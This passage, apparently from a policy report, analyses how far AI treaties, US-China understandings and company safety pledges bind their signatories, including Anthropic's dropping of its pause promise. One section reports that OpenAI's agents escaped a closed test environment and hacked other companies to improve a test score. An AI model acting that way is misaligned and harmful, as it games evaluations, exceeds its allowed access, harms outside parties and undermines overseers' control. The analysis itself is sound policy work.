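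For private companies, each government must declare which of two approaches it will take. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report says that this obligation is binding but does not necessarily require new laws, and that voluntary measures can be among those a government uses. A government can change its choice at any time. (Companies sometimes get a similar choice, as when xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.)

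Marija Pejčinović Burić, then secretary general of the Council of Europe, presented the convention in May 2024 as a treaty that would ensure AI "upholds people's rights". In its announcement, reproduced in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, the Council defended letting each party choose how to apply the treaty to companies as necessary because legal systems differ. Its parliamentary assembly, however, had considered companies' self-imposed principles inadequate for regulating AI. CAIDP also records that civil society groups warned in 2023 that exemptions for national security could help authoritarian governments.

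Those exemptions have limits. National security work must still respect international law and democratic institutions, and the convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. It also covers the civilian uses of systems that have security uses too. The wording on defence comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the Council's work. But the limits on the exemptions would not protect a rival worried about military AI.

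Even where the convention applies fully, it often requires little that is new. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency and discrimination, so existing law may be enough. They must assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but they need not impose one. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports to the others within two years of joining. There are no international inspectors, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

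The convention permits one reservation, for federal states. The United States could use it to avoid promising that California or Texas would pass the necessary laws, although the convention would still apply to the federal government. Because the text already contains the main exemptions, a government has little need for any other reservation. Ratifying without reservations therefore doesn't signal unusual commitment to a rival. A party can also withdraw easily, on about three months' notice.

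### Three declarations

The declarations on private companies reveal more than the signatures because each government has to say how it will treat its own industry. Overheid.nl listed three such declarations by October 2026.

When Norway signed, it declared that it would apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, and it set no further conditions. Norway has not ratified, so the declaration still only states what it will do if it becomes a party.

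The EU formally made the same choice when it ratified, but it will apply those chapters to companies through EU law, including the 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI products. Its declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, so it might not cover a European firm that built a system solely for customers abroad. The EU's promise is the most dependable of the three, because the EU has ratified and has a law to carry it out.

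The EU's ratification also required the least change, because the EU had passed the AI Act before it signed the convention. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Because of the screening problem, ratification is good evidence that the EU will follow rules like these but weak evidence that the convention made it do so. Ratification might matter more later, if a majority wanted to repeal parts of the AI Act and had to consider the convention first.

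When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it chose "other appropriate measures" for companies and did not say what they would be. Other governments therefore know much less about what Ukraine will do than about what Norway will do. Ukraine may be reluctant to regulate, or its wartime government may just want to keep its options open. Ukraine also excluded the territory occupied by Russia until the war ends and Ukraine regains control there. This exclusion is easy to justify, because Ukraine cannot enforce rules in places it does not govern.

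None of these three statements is formally a reservation. The AI convention lets governments choose between obligations, and Article 17 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to make clear which option it accepts. From a rival's point of view, however, a vague promise of "other measures" can have much the same effect as a reservation, because it may leave companies free of the AI convention's main rules.

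The database listed no declaration from the United States or the United Kingdom. Neither is late, because a government can make its choice either when it signs or when it ratifies.

### What the American signature forbids

As a signatory, the United States must not defeat the convention's object and purpose, which is to ensure that AI activities are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This purpose is so general that it is hard to say what would defeat it.

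If a federal agency used a biased AI system to reject benefit claims, it could stop using the system before ratification, so on the narrow reading of the interim obligation the United States would not be in breach. The United States could be in breach if core obligations bind from signature, but even then a signatory would hardly owe more than a full party. Military AI and most training would still be outside the convention. A government laboratory that trained a model with 10^29 operations the day after the United States signed would almost certainly have broken no duty under the convention.

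The case would be stronger only if the United States acted against the convention itself, for example by pressing other signatories to promise never to apply it to American companies. That would interfere with their ability to carry out the convention, and it would resemble the agreements the Bush administration sought to protect Americans from the International Criminal Court. But the other signatories could refuse, and the United States could unsign the convention before asking.

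### What China and Russia can infer

China and Russia have not signed the AI convention, but neither was eligible, so their absence is not evidence of their intentions. The convention is open to members of the Council of Europe, the EU and 11 other countries that helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan and Canada. China was not among them, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. In the earlier calculation, the probability of signing would therefore be zero for both a sincere China and an insincere one.

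Once the convention is in force, its parties can invite other countries to join by unanimous agreement. If Ukraine ratified, it could keep Russia out by itself. The preamble condemns the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship, and refers to extending cooperation to states "that share the same values". The negotiators probably did not write it with Chinese membership in mind.

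The United States has therefore promised China nothing by signing. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither rights nor duties for an outside state without its consent, so China could not complain of a breach even if the United States ratified the AI convention and then ignored it. China also could not offer to keep the same rules in return, whereas mutual restraint gave the Soviet Union and the United States a reason to respect SALT II.

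The signature should barely change China's estimate of American intentions. The convention would hinder an American government so little that it could sign whether it planned to restrain its most powerful models or to build them as fast as possible. The Biden administration signed two months before an election that its party lost, so the signature is even weaker evidence of what the next government intended. It is better evidence that the Biden administration wanted to work with its allies on AI in 2024.

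An American declaration on private companies would be more informative. If the United States ratified and made the same choice as Norway, it would probably need new laws, and other governments could learn from the fight to pass them how much support the convention had in Congress. If it promised only "other appropriate measures", it could point to the voluntary commitments its companies had already made. Beijing would learn little from either choice about military AI or the size of the next training run.

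## AI understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have not signed an agreement on AI. Since 2024 they have made each other several promises in separate press releases. The only account of another promise comes from an American official's television interview. Both governments say they want to keep AI under human control, but neither can easily check whether the other does so. Each can more easily check whether the other answers messages on the AI incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026.

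### Joint statements, parallel statements and oral accounts

A joint statement is a single text that all the governments involved have approved, such as the five nuclear powers' 2016 statement on nuclear testing. They can argue about what it means but can't deny having agreed to it. In parallel statements, each government publishes its own account of a meeting. A promise that appears in both is hard to deny, but each government chooses its own wording and can leave out what it dislikes.

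An oral account by one side gives a rival the least to rely on. If an American official says on television what Xi Jinping agreed to, Beijing can reply that the official misunderstood, or say nothing, and there is no document to settle the matter.

All three are political commitments, so breaking one has only a political cost, which is roughly

expected cost = chance of detection × chance that others accept the promise existed × punishment

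Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a promise brings a penalty of 100 if the breach is detected and others believe the promise was made. If China ignored an alert on the incident channel, the United States would have a 90% chance of noticing, and parallel statements would give an 80% chance that others believed the promise was made, so the expected penalty would be 72. If China let software order an attack without human involvement, the United States might have a 5% chance of finding out. With only an oral account of the promise, which others might believe 20% of the time, the expected penalty would be 1. A joint statement that nobody could deny would raise it only to 5. A clearer record of a promise therefore adds little when a breach is unlikely to be detected.

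Spoken promises occasionally bind a state in law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements, including a television interview with its defence minister, had bound it to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But one government cannot bind another by describing what the other promised.

### From Geneva to Washington, 2024–2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 on the need for talks on AI risk, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for that purpose on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Washington Times (2024), citing an American official, reported that the Chinese delegation rejected limits on AI in nuclear forces.

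China changed its position within months. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The shift gave Washington some information, because China had just shown it was willing to refuse. But the wording covers only the decision itself, not the early-warning systems and planning software that would inform it, and few leaders would want to give a machine the final say anyway.

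The Geneva dialogue then lapsed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper story from May 2026, quotes a former official who urged the incoming Trump team to continue it and found little interest. According to the story, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, revived the idea of talks before Trump visited Beijing that month.

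After Trump's visit, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

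When Xi came to Washington in September, both governments put the promise in writing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House also announced the dialogue and the channel. Only one government had announced the promise in May, so its later confirmation by both is a reason not to dismiss one-sided accounts altogether.

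The two September accounts still differ on the forum's name. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders chose that term, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference could matter if one side reported incidents involving any AI system and the other reported only those involving its most advanced models.

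Bessent also described a fuller agenda than China did. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). China's summary includes neither topic. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has published no clear agenda and so has left the United States to propose many of the topics.

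### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of the guardrails. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he also spoke against global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He could want a minimum deal with China while opposing global rules, but Beijing has little basis for predicting what he would accept.

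China's account does not mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, but says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

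A drone that picked out and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first of these promises but probably not the others. No written statement from either government contains any of them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Bessent's interview is unlikely to bind even the United States, because he was describing an agreement in loose terms and a treasury secretary does not normally make commitments about weapons.

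| Promise | Form | Where the two accounts agree | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear-weapon decisions, November 2024 | Parallel statements | On the principle | Very little |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Parallel statements | On holding talks and setting up a channel | Whether officials meet and answer messages |
| AI guardrails, November 2026 | Reported agreement, missing from China's account | On the need to address AI risks, at most | Nothing until someone says what they are |
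| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | American oral account | China has published nothing on it | Very little |

### The wider declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other countries could endorse. Its recommended measures include testing military AI, training the people who use it and being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The final version left out an early draft's call for human control over nuclear weapons.

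The same month, a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, called REAIM, began in The Hague. Both the United States and China endorsed its first text, a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear-weapon decisions. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden, so China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint was poor evidence of its view on that point. China may have objected to other parts of the text, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

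Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Countries can still endorse the Political Declaration, but it has no inspectors and no procedure for leaving, so a government could stop following it without telling anyone. For now, these texts are useful to Beijing mostly as evidence of what American allies think.

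### What each promise would let a rival see

Either government can test the incident channel by using it. Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their Cold War hotline every hour. If American officials sent alerts about minor incidents, either useful answers within the hour or repeated silence would help them predict how China would behave in a serious one.

It is harder to learn whether the other side reports its own incidents. If no alert arrives for a year, either nothing went wrong or someone hid it. American agencies could compare the alerts with the incidents they discover independently. If they learned of four serious incidents involving Chinese models and China had reported one of them, they could guess that it was reporting about a quarter of its serious incidents.

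But China could answer that the other three were not serious, because neither government has said publicly what counts as a reportable incident or who would staff the channel. The same EconoTimes article notes that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. It is unclear whether the United States would have to alert Beijing if that happened to a Chinese agency. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

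An AI incident hotline might also go unanswered in a crisis. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China-US Focus has called the value of such a hotline questionable because earlier channels had problems like this.

Outsiders can partly check whether promises about testing are kept. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so American researchers can examine how those models behave. The researchers can't see what the developer did before release, or what it does with models it doesn't release.

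Human control of weapons is much harder to observe than the missile silos that satellites could count under SALT II. A command centre where an officer weighs each strike looks the same from above as one where software decides, and a government could switch between the two by changing a setting. Giving an officer ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy the words "a human being involved" while leaving the officer almost no control.

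The two countries made a similar promise in 1998, when Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin said they would not target their nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could verify that promise, and either could reverse it within minutes. A rival's best reason to believe the promise of human control is that the leaders making it have their own grounds to fear a false alarm. That reason existed before the promise, and it weakens if a government comes to think that waiting for a human would lose it a war.

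### Routes through Washington after January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, after winning the November elections. The route a fuller deal would take depends on what the deal requires.

Trump could probably make the incident channel legally binding on his own authority if it only required the governments to notify each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on nuclear accidents in 1971 and on incidents at sea in 1972. The United States concluded both as executive agreements, and they took effect on signature.

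A deal that required American companies to test models or report incidents would probably need legislation. A congressional-executive agreement is the most natural route, because one statute could approve the deal and impose the requirements. It would need Trump's signature, Democratic votes in both houses and probably 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats who want domestic AI rules might support it, but they could also add conditions that Trump or Xi would reject.

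Binding limits on military AI would be the hardest to conclude without Congress, since the 1961 arms control statute might well apply. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need many Republicans. Republican senators might find it easier to support a deal with China from Trump than from a Democrat, as with earlier nuclear treaties. For now, though, the president is more of an obstacle than the Senate. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

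To learn what the president has already promised, the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can use a 2022 law to ask the State Department for the text of a non-binding instrument. But the agreement that Bessent described may not have a written text.

### Is informal agreement enough?

Governments can make informal promises quickly. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Both governments announced the channel within a week. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, was ratified sixteen years after it was signed, and nobody can say what the largest AI models will be like that far ahead.

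Informal understandings also suit governments that do not trust each other. A formal text would require both sides to define "serious incident" and perhaps to reveal how they monitor their companies, whereas a channel can start with cases that embarrass neither side. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, such as exercises and technical exchanges on testing. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, told ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". SALT II shows that two rivals can observe detailed limits for years based on political commitments.

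But SALT II had a long, precise text. Without one, a government can follow its own version of a promise and honestly deny breaking it. The three versions of the military pledge already make that possible. The Geneva dialogue also lapsed after one change of president, and nobody had to announce or explain it.

An informal 2015 deal on hacking had mixed results. Presidents Obama and Xi said that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain, and each government published its own account. Chinese intrusions into American companies declined for a while, though the decline had begun before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The United States could make that accusation because investigators can sometimes trace a hacking attack. It would struggle to establish whether a human or an AI system had approved a Chinese military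 strike.

I think the lack of a binding text does the least harm to the incident channel, because each side can judge the other by its replies. The lack probably matters most for promises such as testing models before release, because outsiders can see some of what a company does and a precise text would help them identify a breach.

The channel's link to trade may be a bigger weakness. The first round of the AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In August 2022 China suspended several military channels in protest at the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. It could likewise suspend the AI channel without notice in a dispute over tariffs or chips.

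## Safety commitments signed by AI companies

A company's chief executive or board approves its safety promises without a separate ratification step, and can usually change them later. Most such promises therefore resemble political commitments between governments. But companies, unlike states, are subject to governments, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty without the company's consent. California and the European Union have begun to do this.

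Some promises can be enforced without a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A customer can also write a safety promise into a contract, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about such a promise in a securities filing. But a competing laboratory or a foreign government would rarely have a claim of its own.

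Joint restraint is also harder for companies than for states, which are free to agree on limits to what they build. Companies that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from restricting supply together.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included searching their models for dangerous flaws, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could have argued that it had no obligations. The September text covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

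*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. It answers each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

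The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Some companies got full marks because they made no such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
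| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues also report a score of 22.9% for the protection of model weights, but 17% fits their other results. The 16 companies could earn at most 48 points in total on the three questions. Eleven scored zero and the other five scored at most two points each, so the total cannot exceed 10 points, or 21%.

The study measures disclosure, not compliance. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it, even though the companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

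It is also hard to tell whether the pledges changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74% on average, and the rest about 40%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. A high score helps a competitor predict how OpenAI will behave, but because of the screening problem, it is weak evidence that the pledge would restrain OpenAI if its interests changed.

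### Who met the Seoul terms

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework stating when it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold. The companies had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish their frameworks. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

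METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by March 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. METR still listed frameworks from the other six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu) as missing in December 2025.

Probably fewer than twelve companies fully met the terms. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep at least part of the promise. These included Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Some companies may have improved their frameworks since.

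Publishing a safety framework was also the easiest part of the commitments. Outsiders can hardly check the promise not to build a model above the risk threshold, because each company sets its own threshold and tests its own models. Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese, so their signatures give an American developer very little reassurance. Inflection also lacked a framework, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft before the Seoul summit, and it may have had no advanced model to write one about.

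### Signing one chapter of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and respect copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models must also manage serious risks. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all three chapters, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

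xAI's choice works much like a state's reservation, and it shows which obligations the company found too costly. xAI accepted the rules on dangerous models and called the copyright provisions overreach. A competitor worried about safety would rather have xAI's signature on that chapter than on the other two.

The AI Act applies to Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the EU's code of practice, so the comparison with treaties fails when a company refuses to sign. Each company must show by other means that it meets the duties covered by the chapters it did not sign. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence about how carefully it will treat dangerous models, particularly because it had already published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments.

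### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached certain levels of capability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

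The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The company kept its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but it turned stricter future measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company's restraint might not make the world safer, because if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

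Anthropic (2026) also gave a more technical reason. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and those results did not prove that the models could help anyone build a weapon. The company could no longer make a strong case either that the risk was low or that it was high enough to persuade governments to act.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right and that the old policy created bad incentives. Reaching the next threshold could have forced a years-long pause, which gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not reached it.

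Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy, answered that he had claimed only that its conditions for a pause were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking the promise was binding, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had relied on it.

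Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but that it still broke its word and made later agreements between laboratories and governments harder. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They value the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, and they never thought a pause was very likely. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports.

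Neither side disputes that Anthropic could always revise the policy on its own, the fact that matters most to a competitor. The change took effect the day the company announced it, so anyone relying on the promise got no notice. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length, as the exit clauses of arms control treaties often require.

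The promise still had some value, since Karnofsky credits the policy with defences against misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have built. The company met the requirements it could manage and dropped the promise before the more demanding ones applied, much as the United States kept to SALT II until compliance would have meant giving up weapons it wanted.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are a little softer. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy does not require it. Every company is free to pause, though, so a competitor learns little from this.

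### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. METR had suggested clauses of this kind in 2023 so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025 and promised to publicly announce any change it made under it.

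A company with an escape clause, unlike a treaty party responding to a material breach, can relax its safeguards even if its competitor has broken no promise. It also judges the competitor's conduct from outside, so mistakes could undo such promises. Once one company relaxes its safeguards in error, the other has a real reason to follow. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has lowered its safeguards. The chance that neither makes this mistake in two years is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. If better evidence cut the error rate to 1%, that chance would rise to 85%.

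Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. Under its 2026 policy, the company begins with weaker safeguards and will add to them in certain situations.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay if it cannot make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
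| All competitors with such models can make that case | To match their overall level of safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could greatly speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as weapons or AI. The condition about all competitors resembles the test ban treaty's list of 44 states, because a single holdout can keep the promise from applying. If Anthropic had five such competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 33% chance of getting it about all five. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a condition applies. In such cases, the old policy kept the safeguards in place, while the new one usually leaves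 Anthropic free to proceed.

### What California and the EU can enforce

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary policies would eventually shape regulation, and to some extent they have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares California's law with the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

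| Voluntary promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required | Companies that sign the safety chapter must write one and give it to the regulator |
| Protect model weights | The framework must describe how | Required |
| Report serious incidents | Required, normally within 15 days | Required |
| Stop if the risks are too high | Only if the company's own framework promises this | Companies that sign the safety chapter may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |

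Anthropic signed the safety chapter, so a version of its promise to pause still applies in Europe, though it is weak because the company largely decides which risks are acceptable.

SB 53 has a similar gap. It makes a company's framework enforceable while it lasts, but the company could replace a strict promise with a loose one as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law also bars materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, which should make secret non-compliance riskier.

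California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For the same company, that is up to $600 million, which could exceed the profit from releasing a model a month early.

Both laws are too new for anyone to know how strictly officials will enforce them. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin fining these companies, and the EU amended the Act that year through its Digital Omnibus on AI, as the law firm White & Case notes. In California, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently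 for long periods. The dispute was about loose wording, like the one over Soviet telemetry under SALT II, but the state's attorney general could take this one to court.

### Offers to slow down together

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training, and later said that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

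A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but the statement contained no promises from any company. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations and did not call for a slowdown now.

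The title of the Axios article calls the companies' problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 10. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4. If a law imposed a penalty of 5 for racing, each would do better by slowing down, getting 8 instead of 5 if the other slowed down and 1 instead of −1 if the other raced. Both companies could therefore sincerely support such a law and still refuse to slow down without it.

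In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. They argued that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act. Independent verification would address the problem of mistaken accusations, though the companies might first need assurances about antitrust law.

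Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that September, and other major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In November he asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

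This offer resembles a signature subject to ratification, with Congress as the veto player. Anthropic would give up little by making it if Congress never acted, just as Clinton could accept an ambitious Kyoto target without having to meet it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Competitors may also suspect that a leading company wants to limit the pace of AI development to preserve its position.

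Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the proposed wait without needing Congress to act, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the proposed period, so the burden is probably modest, but the voluntary wait is better evidence of the company's intentions than support for a law that may never pass. A competitor would still want proof that the delay happens and that Anthropic would otherwise have moved faster.

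### Can outsiders see what restraint costs?

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET paper, discusses an earlier case in which Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. The company said it had used the model for safety research first and had not wanted to speed up competition. The delay gave OpenAI a head start with customers, so it looks like a costly signal. CSET thought few people noticed, because Anthropic explained the decision in the middle of a long document on its website.

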